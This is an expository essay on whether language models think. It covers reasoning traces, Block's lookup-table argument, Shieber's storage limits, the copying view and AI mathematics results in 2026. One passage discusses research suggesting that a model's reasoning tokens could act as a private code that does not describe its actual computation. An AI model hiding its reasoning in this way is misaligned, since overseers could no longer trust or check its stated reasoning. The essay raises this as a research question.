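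So an improvement after writing is weak evidence that the words carried the intermediate results, because it may only show that the model had more positions in which to compute. But dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they cannot take a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots remains within TC⁰, and the problems that need long chains of dependent steps lie outside it if the usual conjectures hold. The measurements by Brauer and colleagues are consistent with this limit. When DeepSeek V3 was given dots, its intermediate values formed in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but were spread across more positions. When it wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

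The filler findings therefore don't refute the stronger claim for written results that the model later uses. To find out which results it uses, researchers have to change them, as in the test with 282 and 292.

### Recomputing the activations

Brauer and colleagues could also work out what the model had computed while it processed the filler. Their method recovered the intermediate values from the activations 82–94% of the time, using another language model to pick the most likely candidates. The question, the dots and the model's weights are enough to reproduce those activations, although an ordinary reader can learn nothing from the dots alone.

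This holds for any output of a standard transformer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain that only the tokens persist from one pass to the next. The software usually stores some activations to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the tokens. It would not need to repeat the random draws, because the recorded text already contains their outcomes. In practice the recomputed states differ slightly from the originals, because computers round numbers and different hardware may add them in a different order, although Levy and colleagues describe the states as exactly the same.

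An investigator who has a language model's weights, the prompt and the full token sequence can rerun the model and examine its computation at any word. This isn't possible with a human manuscript. A historian who has Darwin's notebooks cannot recover the state of his brain when he wrote a given line, and a living author has changed by the time she rereads her draft.

The full sequence includes any hidden instructions and reasoning trace, which published records may leave out. The procedure also works on text the model did not write. If someone feeds a chapter of *Middlemarch* to a model, it computes activations for every word. Those activations show how the model processes the novel but not how George Eliot composed it. The investigator therefore needs independent evidence that this model wrote the text and that nobody edited it afterwards.

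### Notebooks and thinking aloud

Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas Inga, the other person in the example, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers call their position "active externalism" because it gives the environment an active role in driving cognition.

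The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in Clark and Chalmers's argument. The first is that processing outside the brain can be part of a person's mind, as with a calculator she always carries and uses. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that a particular belief can be located outside the brain. The case for treating a written "282" as part of a model's thinking needs only the first claim. In one respect this case is stronger than Otto's, because Otto still has some memory in his head, while a model carries nothing from one pass to the next that it could not rebuild from the tokens.

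But nobody doubts that Otto thinks. The argument about his notebook is about where his thinking stops, while the dispute about a language model is whether it thinks at all. A spreadsheet also stores intermediate sums that other cells read back, and few people would call it a thinker. So the notebook argument supports only the claim that, if what the model does is cognition, its written steps can be part of it.

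Psychologists also use words as evidence of a process. In protocol analysis, they ask people to think aloud while solving a problem, then study the transcript. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended the practice on the condition that researchers can explain how people produce the reports. On their account, people who think aloud put into words what they are already attending to in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 can say "two hundred and eighty-two" when she works out 6 times 47. She can report much less reliably how "six sevens" brought 42 to mind, because she never attended to that process. Thinking aloud also should not change her thinking, unless she is told to report information she would not otherwise have attended to.

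A reasoning trace fits only part of Ericsson and Simon's account. The model can use the written numbers in its next steps, much as a person uses the contents of short-term memory. But writing them down can turn failure into success, whereas Ericsson and Simon wanted speech that accompanies thinking without changing it. On hard serial problems, a trace is much more like a notebook, which has a claim to be part of the thinking because its owner would do worse without it. Protocol analysis therefore gives little support for reading such a trace as a commentary.

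### A working state is not an explanation

Levy and colleagues argue this last point by imagining a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. She would write down what she needs next, leave out most of the calculation and perhaps use private abbreviations, so an onlooker could easily misread the board. They think reasoning tokens are similarly a computational state that lets the process continue and need not describe what has happened so far.

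Their example is the Catalan numbers, which come up in counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each one by multiplying pairs of earlier numbers and adding the products:

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers, but a reader who sees only the list cannot tell how the program got 42. A different program could multiply 14 by 18 and divide by 6. A third could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it, so that the list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works just as well. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise be a code for something else.

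Levy and colleagues accept that text can be part of the process. They object to the further assumption that the model did what the words mean in English. How serious this objection is depends on the text. Interventions can sometimes settle the matter, as they would for two of the Catalan programs. If someone changes the written 5 to a 6 before the last step, the program that adds products gives 44, while the program that uses only the 14 still gives 42. The altered carry in 8,493 × 7 was a test of this sort, and the model treated the 4 as an ordinary 4. But the researchers had trained it on that kind of working, so the result is little evidence about the prose of a large model. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on human language inclines models to use words in their usual sense. A private code is possible, but that is not evidence that models commonly use one, and only experiments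 on particular traces can show how far to trust those traces.

### A proposal to study archived traces

The preprint *Experiential Traces* proposes treating archived reasoning as a record of machine cognition. Users of models such as Claude can export their conversations together with the extended reasoning. Researchers would collect these exports from volunteers, under the supervision of an ethics board, and sort the traces with fixed rules, leaving ambiguous cases to a vote among several models. They would also put the same request in emotionally different wordings and compare the resulting reasoning. The abstract describes a programme and reports no results. The preprint has had very little review, and nobody has evaluated it or started a discussion on Sciety, a website that gathers public evaluations of preprints.

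Collecting the traces with their conversations is sensible, because a trace is hard to interpret without the request that led to it. The proposed checks are weaker. The plan uses the exchange between user and model as its standard of truth, and users' corrections as labels for improving the classifier. A user can tell whether the model misunderstood her, but she cannot know what produced the reply. Comparing emotional wordings has a similar weakness, because any model trained on human writing might respond differently to an anxious request and a calm one. A difference between the traces would therefore do little to distinguish cognition from imitation. The proposal also covers consciousness and even "generational trauma" in models, ideas that need far more support than the claim that written steps help produce the answer.

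*From Bias to Social Epistemology*, a paper for a 2026 conference, uses traces more cautiously. It prompts GPT and Gemini with material from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and studies which categories and causes appear in the models' reasoning. The paper treats the traces as reflecting established styles of explanation and does not claim access to the models' internals. This use of the traces does not depend on whether the written reasons produced the answers.

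The more ambitious purpose depends on access to the model's weights, so models with public weights would be a better place to start. Anyone could then change a line in a donated trace, run the model from that point and see whether the answer changes. Outside researchers studying Claude would depend on Anthropic for the activations, because Claude's weights are private.

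## The case that the inner process decides

When researchers change a line in a reasoning trace, they learn something about the process that produced the answer. Some philosophers hold that this process determines whether any thought took place. In their view, two systems could give the same replies to everything anyone might type, even if only one of them was thinking.

### Block's argument

Ned Block defended this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He called it psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, so even a dull person counts.

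Block begins by making his opponent's position, that intelligence is a pattern of behaviour, as strong as he can. He does not let it depend on a judge, because judges make mistakes. ELIZA, a 1960s program, imitated a psychiatrist by matching keywords, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a "sensible" reply without presupposing intelligence. He also lets his opponent define intelligence as a capacity, since a paralysed or unwilling person can think without showing it. On the resulting definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

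This definition survives the usual objections to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and a perfect pretender could show pain without feeling it. Perfectly pretending to be intelligent is harder to imagine, because keeping up the pretence under every possible question would seem to require intelligence. Block's machine is meant to keep it up without any.

English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. A very large team lists every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine searches this stored list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine does the same with conversations that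 begin with A, B and C, and so on. A smaller version stores a tree with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, every system with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The lookup-table machine is logically possible, and it has the capacity for conversations up to the chosen length.
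3. The machine only searches a list, so it is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. Intelligence is therefore not just that capacity.
5. An intelligent being could have the same capacity, so the difference between it and the machine must lie in the processing.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. People stop crediting Jones when they learn his method, which suggests that the ordinary concept of intelligence already excludes performances that only echo someone else's. However, the programmers' role in the machine complicates the example. Drew McDermott's *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) sets a ground rule that sentient beings must not have created the table by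 acting out the replies. Block has an answer, because he says that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. In his view, the machine lacks "richness" in its processing.

Block admits that he can say little about what this richness is, though he suggests it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He compares his position to rejecting a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, which someone can do without having a better definition. That is a fair defence of a counterexample, but it gives an investigator little to look for inside a language model.

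Block's psychologism is only the view that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence. It does not require the processing to be human. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and make films they enjoy, and who turn out to have psychological mechanisms very different from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

### How long a memorising machine could last

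If an interrogator can choose among 10 billion sentences at each of 10 turns, the tree has (10¹⁰)¹⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ branches, each ending in a stored reply. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For an hour's conversation, Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities each. To the objection that such a machine is too large to build, he replies that his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a merely possible machine can refute.

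Palminteri and Wu reject the example because nobody could build the machine. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed that objection into an argument about evidence in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He then asks what a judge can learn from conversation if she accepts a tiny risk of error and some weak assumptions about physics.

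His model is the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a verifier asks unpredictable questions until the answers can't plausibly be luck. Suppose a prover claims to know that two huge networks of points and lines have different patterns of connections. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, scrambles it and asks which it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the patterns differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly in k rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

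Shieber applies this reasoning to conversation by analogy. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and a judge tests it on k sequences drawn at random. The chance that it replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is less than

e^(−k/16)

The probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000, so success on the sample is strong evidence about conversations that nobody has held.

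It is also evidence against memorisation. The storage needed for a fixed set of replies grows in proportion to their length, but the storage needed to cover half of all possible conversations grows exponentially. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ conversations of n characters to prepare for. Shieber estimates that the universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, even if it held one bit in each of the smallest meaningful volumes of space. A table of replies that size would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be only about 800 words.

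Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, tightened the limit by considering how long signals take to travel. Storage is useless to the machine if light cannot bring a reply from it before the test ends. Shieber's supplementary calculations give these limits:

| The machine's storage | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe at the extreme density, ignoring signal time | 37 seconds |
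| The same density, but signals must arrive in time | 27 seconds |
| A lower density, which work on quantum gravity ties to surface area | 18 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In his blog post on what he calls the "blockhead" argument, he rounds the limit to a few seconds, which he considers too short to count as a Turing test.

The same arithmetic applies to real language models. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they hold about 1.1 trillion bits, enough for a complete lookup table covering about 40 characters of conversation, or eight words. The model can converse for much longer than that, so it cannot be a complete lookup table like Block's machine.

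This does not show that the model thinks. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the test, and he allows that another might succeed. His calculation rules out a system that stores every reply separately, but not one that stores general patterns and recombines them. Block describes a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with some of ELIZA's tricks, and he thinks it might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. The calculation also assumes that questions are drawn at random from everything anyone could say, but real questions cluster around familiar topics.

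Block also replies that if Shieber's side defines intelligence as sensible conversation without exponential storage, the definition includes a condition on the inner process, which concedes Block's view of what intelligence is. He seems right, but Shieber argues that a judge can check this condition from outside, by talking to the system. Someone can therefore accept psychologism and still treat a long, freely chosen conversation as overwhelming evidence against a lookup table.

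### What a transcript loses

Shieber's protection depends on questions that nobody could prepare for, whereas a particular text is easy to store. A thousand essays of a thousand words each take up about six megabytes, and a trivial program can print them on request. Because the program reproduces them exactly, the probability of the text given a stored copy is 1.

Shieber explains that interactive proofs are generally not transferable, meaning they convince only the verifier. In the test with the two networks, each of the prover's answers repeats the verifier's secret choice, so anyone who knows the choices can write a flawless record of the exchange without being able to compare networks. A conversation has the same weakness. An interrogator who asks only what a program handles well produces what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", and its transcript looks like that of a fair test. He also gives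 a six-line program that conducts two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's remarks to the other. Both transcripts would look human because the judges wrote every line.

One of Shieber's reviewers objected that readers of scientific papers are in the same position, because they did not run the experiments. Shieber agreed, and answered that readers trust the publishing system because errors usually surface when others repeat the work. A conversation log could earn similar trust. It would be much closer to a real sample if an independent record showed that the developers had fixed the weights before unrelated users wrote their questions, and that nobody had removed the failures. Even then, the log would be evidence only about the model's general capacity. A model that can answer new questions can also recite, so the log could not show that the model had worked out any particular essay.

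### Ben-Yami's reply

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. On his account, the example supports a form of behaviourism, and psychology need not consider inner processes.

A behaviourist might point out that the machine cannot discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished the list. Block replies that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either, and that the programmers could update the machine. He also extends the list beyond typed remarks to everything a robot could see or hear, arguing that an intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many inputs. If the extension works, it is hard to see how the machine's behaviour would still differ from an intelligent being's. Otherwise, longer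 and more varied questioning should reveal a difference.

### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's 1980 argument is often grouped with Block's. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he doesn't understand. He follows the rules for matching the symbols by shape and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because he would be running one and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

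According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and that he still would not understand a word of Chinese even though the whole system would then be inside him. Defenders of the reply say that this assumes what Searle has to prove, namely that the memorised program could not produce understanding that he does not share.

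Searle argues that no system understands merely by manipulating symbols according to a program, however elaborate. Block argues that one trivial way of manipulating symbols is not intelligent, but he thinks that some symbol manipulators are. The systems reply does not show that Block's machine is intelligent, because the system as a whole still only searches a list. If Searle is right, neither a text nor any discovery about a language model's computations could show that the model understands by virtue of its program, whereas if Block is right, whether the model is intelligent depends on what those computations are like.

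Block came closer to Searle when he discussed machines that simulate a person. One such machine contains a description of someone's psychological mechanisms and uses it to calculate what that person would say. Block thought this machine was arguably unintelligent, because manipulating descriptions of thoughts need not be thinking. Shieber found this view hard to distinguish in spirit from Searle's, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that it went too far. Block's confident verdict is about the lookup table, but a network trained to predict human writing has more in common with the simulator.

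### Centaur and the ascription fallacy

More recently, Da Pelo and colleagues have described what they call the ascription fallacy. A researcher commits it when she sees an AI system perform as people do and concludes that it uses the same mechanisms. Their main example is Centaur, the model of human choices discussed earlier.

Centaur's developers built it from Llama 3.1 70B. They transcribed data from 160 psychological experiments into ordinary language, with each text following one participant through a complete session. The experiments covered decision-making, memory and several kinds of learning. The developers froze the original weights and trained a small set of new ones to predict what the participants did. They presented the result as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and reported that its internal representations had become more similar to human brain activity.

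Da Pelo and colleagues answer that it is unsurprising for a system trained to match human choices to match them. They treat the similarity to brain activity as a correlation, which could arise because people and the model receive similar descriptions of the same tasks. Their own analysis of brain scans also found high similarity in models not trained on the task.

The learning task in their comparison of Centaur with other models is called the two-step task. A participant chooses between two options. Each usually leads to its own pair of further options but sometimes leads to the other pair, and the second choice may win a reward. Suppose she wins after an unusual transition. If she simply repeats whatever was rewarded, she will make the same first choice again. If she uses her knowledge of the transitions, she will switch, because the other option leads more often to the pair where she won.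 Her choices are therefore evidence of how she learns.

The other models were five leading language models. The researchers measured how well each one predicted 300 human decisions from 150 trials. Their measure was the negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −Σ log p(aₜ | xₜ)

where aₜ is the choice the person made and xₜ is what the model knew at that point. A lower total means a better fit. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the total, and one to which it gave 50% adds 0.69. Some of the differences between these models and Centaur were not statistically significant.

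These results are suggestive but do not establish that the models fit equally well. A difference can fail to reach significance because the sample is small, and this was one task out of a very wide range. The probabilities are also a problem. The companies that host the models did not always disclose them, so the researchers put each decision to a model 150 times and counted how often its answer matched the person's. They did this at temperature zero, where the software takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. A model that gives one option a 60% chance would then choose it almost every time, and the count would greatly overstate the model's confidence. The replies still varied a little, but that variation comes from irregularities in the computation and is a poor guide to the model's probabilities.

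The objection to Centaur does not depend on this experiment, however, because Centaur's training alone could explain its fit to human choices.

### Unlike human thought, or no thought at all

Someone who accepts this criticism may conclude that nobody has shown that Centaur thinks as people do. She may even conclude, from what researchers know of its design, that it does not think as people do. Neither conclusion implies that it does not think at all. Da Pelo and colleagues compare current AI systems to aeroplanes, which explain little about how birds fly because they fly by different means, but which do still fly.

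Their scoring method, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, has the same limitation. The researchers choose mechanisms from theories of human cognition, give each a weight, and add up the weights of those that a system implements. The total runs from 0 to 1 and, after a conversion that barely changes it, makes up half of the final mark. The other half is split equally between the range of abilities, including sensory and motor ones, and how closely the system matches human accuracy, errors and speed. Block's Martians could behave exactly like people and score only about 0.5 if they used none of the listed mechanisms. A system would also lose marks for being more accurate than people on average. The grid is a reasonable way to judge whether a system is a good model of human psychology, which is its stated purpose, but a low score is not evidence that a system lacks thought.

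To reach that conclusion, a critic needs a reason to think that the model's own kind of processing is not thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss one such argument, by Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang. Stoljar and Zhang argue that if a language model thought, it would be rational. But they also argue that it would not be rational, because its beliefs would be about patterns of words and could not support conclusions about the world. Since both cannot be true, they conclude that the model does not think.

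Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that a thinker must be rational. A teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong does not conclude that the student made no inference. They also describe lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked has still made an inference, although a bad one. Likewise, a model that regularly drew bad inferences would still be a thinker, but an irrational one.

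They also propose a way to test their suspicion that models only associate. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish, may feel sick at its smell for years, even after learning that the one serving was poisoned. Reasons do not break the association. It weakens through extinction, when one thing keeps appearing without the other, or through counterconditioning, when one of them is paired with an opposite reward or penalty. On their test, a mental transition is associative if only these methods, and not reasons, can directly change it.

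They then consider the ways of changing what a language model does. Suppose a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously". Further pretraining on ordinary text, where the words seldom occur together, removes the habit, which they count as extinction. If human raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it, which they count as counterconditioning. Changing the temperature affects the random draws in general, not any one transition directly. They call conversation the especially tricky case but argue that it is not rational persuasion either.

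Much depends on that last judgement. The effects of training do little to settle it, because marks and corrections also change how students infer. If a user says that a tarpaulin covered the lawn during last night's rain, a current model will usually withdraw the conclusion that the grass is wet. This looks like responding to a reason, which the lutefisk eater cannot do. Someone who favours association as the explanation can say that the word "tarpaulin" brings up "dry". That explanation would be more convincing for a familiar example than for an invented rule with several exceptions, where the model has to combine the premises correctly.

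Correct answers alone would not show that a model itself makes inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that seeing requires inference, because the eyes receive ambiguous information, but we attribute those inferences to a person's visual system rather than to the person. Likewise, a model might produce a valid proof through inferences made by one of its components rather than by the model as a whole. Psychologists have a workable distinction between what a person does and what her visual system does, but it is much less clear where to draw that line in a language model.

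Even if the associative account is right, it does not support the conclusion that models do not think. People call it thinking when "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, and Gottlieb and colleagues see no reason to describe a model differently when it makes the same kind of transition. A purely associative mind would differ greatly from a human one, which also draws inferences. A model with such a mind could write essays by thinking, but a reader would be wrong to suppose that it reached their conclusions because the premises supported them.

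## Whether the texts only repeat human thinking

A reader can doubt that a model's essays are evidence of thought without having a theory of thought. Developers train models to continue human writing, which is full of signs of thinking, such as "therefore", "on reflection", or an objection followed by a reply. A model that has learned this task well will produce the same signs whether or not it thinks. The signs are about as probable without thought as with it, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is the copying view, and its defenders have used it to question whether models understand meaning, reason or feel anything.

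### Parrots and mimics

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. Such a model receives only the form of expressions, such as marks on paper. They took meaning to be a relation between that form and what someone uses it to communicate, which usually concerns the world outside language.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts answering in place of one of the people. It manages small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

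The story was a poor forecast of what models would fail to do. Current models usually give sensible answers to requests like this one. They are trained on far more text than two people's messages, and some of it explains how to deal with bears. Many are also trained on images, not only text. Bender and Koller could still say that a useful reply does not require understanding, but then their argument would rest entirely on their premises about meaning, and the octopus's failure would add no support.

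A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Their reason, quoted in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), was that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They concluded that there is no intention to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind the text, and that the reader supplies any sense it seems to make. This is mainly a claim about meaning, but whether a system has a model of the world is also a question about cognition.

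In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) apply the copying view to abductive reasoning, the step from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, a woman who finds her laptop missing and footprints by the window may consider whether a burglar took it or a friend borrowed it, and accept whichever explains the facts best. They argue that a model's text resembles this kind of reasoning because the model learned patterns from reasoning that people wrote down, such as that "because" often introduces an explanation and that written steps tend to go with correct solutions. They think the model generates candidate explanations without checking them against reality.

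One argument that the texts only repeat human thinking is that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. It probably would, but a person educated only in astrology might do the same, and she would still be drawing inferences. The example shows that a model depends on its sources, but not that it fails to reason from them.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a difficulty in testing AI for consciousness, which they call the gaming problem. Researchers who study animals look for behavioural signs of feeling, such as tending a wound. A crab has not read about human pain, so nobody can explain its behaviour as imitation of humans. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about pain, so it can produce the expected signs without feeling pain.

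The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober reach a similar conclusion from an account of mimicry. A mimic has an outward feature because that feature resembles one in something else and an observer responds to the resemblance. The observer therefore cannot infer from the feature alone that the mimic also has what the feature indicates in the thing it mimics. Chatbots speak like people for the same kind of reason, so their speech alone is not a good reason to think they are conscious.

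This conclusion is limited, because an argument from mimicry can remove a reason for attributing a trait to the mimic but gives no reason to deny that the mimic has it. The viceroy butterfly, for example, has wings like the monarch's, and birds that have learned that monarchs taste bad leave it alone. Its wings are poor evidence of its taste, since they might look that way even if it were delicious. But when biologists tested viceroys on birds, they found that viceroys taste bad too.

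How well the argument carries over to cognition depends on the sign of thought in question. A model can copy the tone of someone reasoning, including the hesitations, without reasoning, but copying a mathematician's tone does not make a new theorem true. When a text solves a problem, someone can check the solution without considering how closely the text resembles human writing. Anyone who holds that the text only repeats human thinking then has to explain where the solution came from.

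### What the training history leaves open

Grzankowski and colleagues examine the argument that training already explains a model's text, so there is no need to suppose that the model reasons. They point out that this argument works only if the explanation from training is the better one and the two explanations compete, so that anyone who accepts one has to give up the other.

Explaining a text by the model's training is often compatible with explaining it by reasoning. A model might learn in training to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning or by a shortcut. The explanation from training is simpler, but it predicts very little. It fits both a model that solves every version of the false-belief test and one that fails when the story changes. The hypothesis that the model can keep track of people's beliefs predicts success on other tests of the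 same ability, so failure on those tests would count against it.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept the argument in one case. They agree with Birch and Andrews that training on human writing, which contains many descriptions of experience, plausibly fully explains why a model describes experiences of its own.

The parrots paper makes the stronger claim that a model with the wrong history cannot understand what it writes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the paper has not shown that models lack a picture of the reader. When developers adjust a model to give replies that people prefer, the model may well learn to represent what people want. This is only a possibility, but the parrots argument is incomplete unless it is ruled out.

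Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Like Millière and Buckner, they deny that a system that completes text must therefore do nothing more, since a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil and is also a great painting. They also deny that strange mistakes show the absence of a mind, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Their own argument starts from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They combine these with assumptions about how mental states are connected, so that observing one supports attributing many others to ChatGPT.

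The copying view challenges the initial observation that the texts show understanding. A shopper who sees a pear in a bowl can normally say that it is a pear without further argument. Once she learns that the shop also sells wax pears, looking is no longer enough. Reasoning that pears have seeds, and therefore this one does, doesn't help because she is no longer sure that it is a pear. Similarly, the links between understanding, belief and knowledge add no support if the initial observation is in doubt. The shopper can settle the matter by cutting the pear open, and investigators of language models need tests in which copying and reasoning would lead to different texts.

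### How researchers test for copying

The most direct test is to search the training data for the question or its answer, for example by looking for long runs of identical words. Such a search can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can seldom run one because, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, companies usually keep their training data private.

Researchers can also alter a familiar problem so that the stored answer becomes wrong. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer in versions where the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly a man. The models had evidently matched the story to the stored answer.

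People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Such a mistake shows that the model or person relied on a stored answer that time. It is much weaker evidence that they could not have worked the answer out.

A drop in accuracy on altered problems therefore needs careful reading. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of published problems but only 60% of altered versions that are just as hard (the figures are invented). If it remembered the answers to a share r of the published problems and worked out the others at its usual rate of 60%, then

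r + (1 − r) × 0.60 = 0.90

which gives r = 0.75. The model remembered three-quarters of the published answers, so its original score was a poor measure of its ability. Yet it could solve most of the problems without remembering anything. The calculation assumes that the remembered problems were no easier or harder for the model than the rest.

It is also unclear how different an altered problem has to be from the original. If a researcher only changes the names in the story of Maxi's chocolate, a model could still apply a stored pattern. Grzankowski and colleagues think such minor variants may reasonably count as contamination, but they know of no clear threshold. People also do better on reasoning tests when the material is familiar, and a rule that excluded all help from earlier examples would disqualify most students who pass an exam.

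Problems written after a system's training ended give better protection against recall. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, sets new problems every year. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached gold-medal standard there. This is strong evidence that the systems were not recalling complete answers, but olympiad problems belong to a genre with well-known tricks.

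First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used problems further from familiar exercises. Leading experts set ten problems from their own specialised fields, at least a couple of which had been open for years before the experts solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Fewer people can check the answers to more original problems, and OpenAI warns that it is hard to know whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

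### Problems listed as open

An unsolved problem seems ideal for testing whether a model can do more than copy human solutions, provided someone has first established that nobody has written one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and had made progress on eleven more. According to a report reposted by SoylentNews, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site meant that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed.

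The researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts. The solutions were evidence of other people's reasoning, but the episode still had some value as evidence, because the program did something useful when it recognised that an old paper, written in different terminology, answered a question. The mathematician Terence Tao considers this kind of literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

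A result from May 2026 is much harder to explain as retrieval. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an AI-generated disproof that came out of evaluating an unreleased model. A disproof of a famous conjecture is much less likely to sit unnoticed in a journal than a solution to an obscure problem. A model that merely repeated Erdős's opinion would also have got the answer wrong.

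The written proofs of such results have been less reliable than their conclusions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a reviewing tool that runs on leading language models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on unit distances. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. When a question has only two possible answers, a true conclusion is weak evidence because a guess could easily be right. The successful revisions are better evidence because they suggest that much of each argument was sound.

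Another case in the same work favours the copying view. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a 2022 conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis in algebra, and OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further reviews by OpenAI's own systems found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. A text can therefore look enough like a proof to pass several reviews without being a valid one.

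### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

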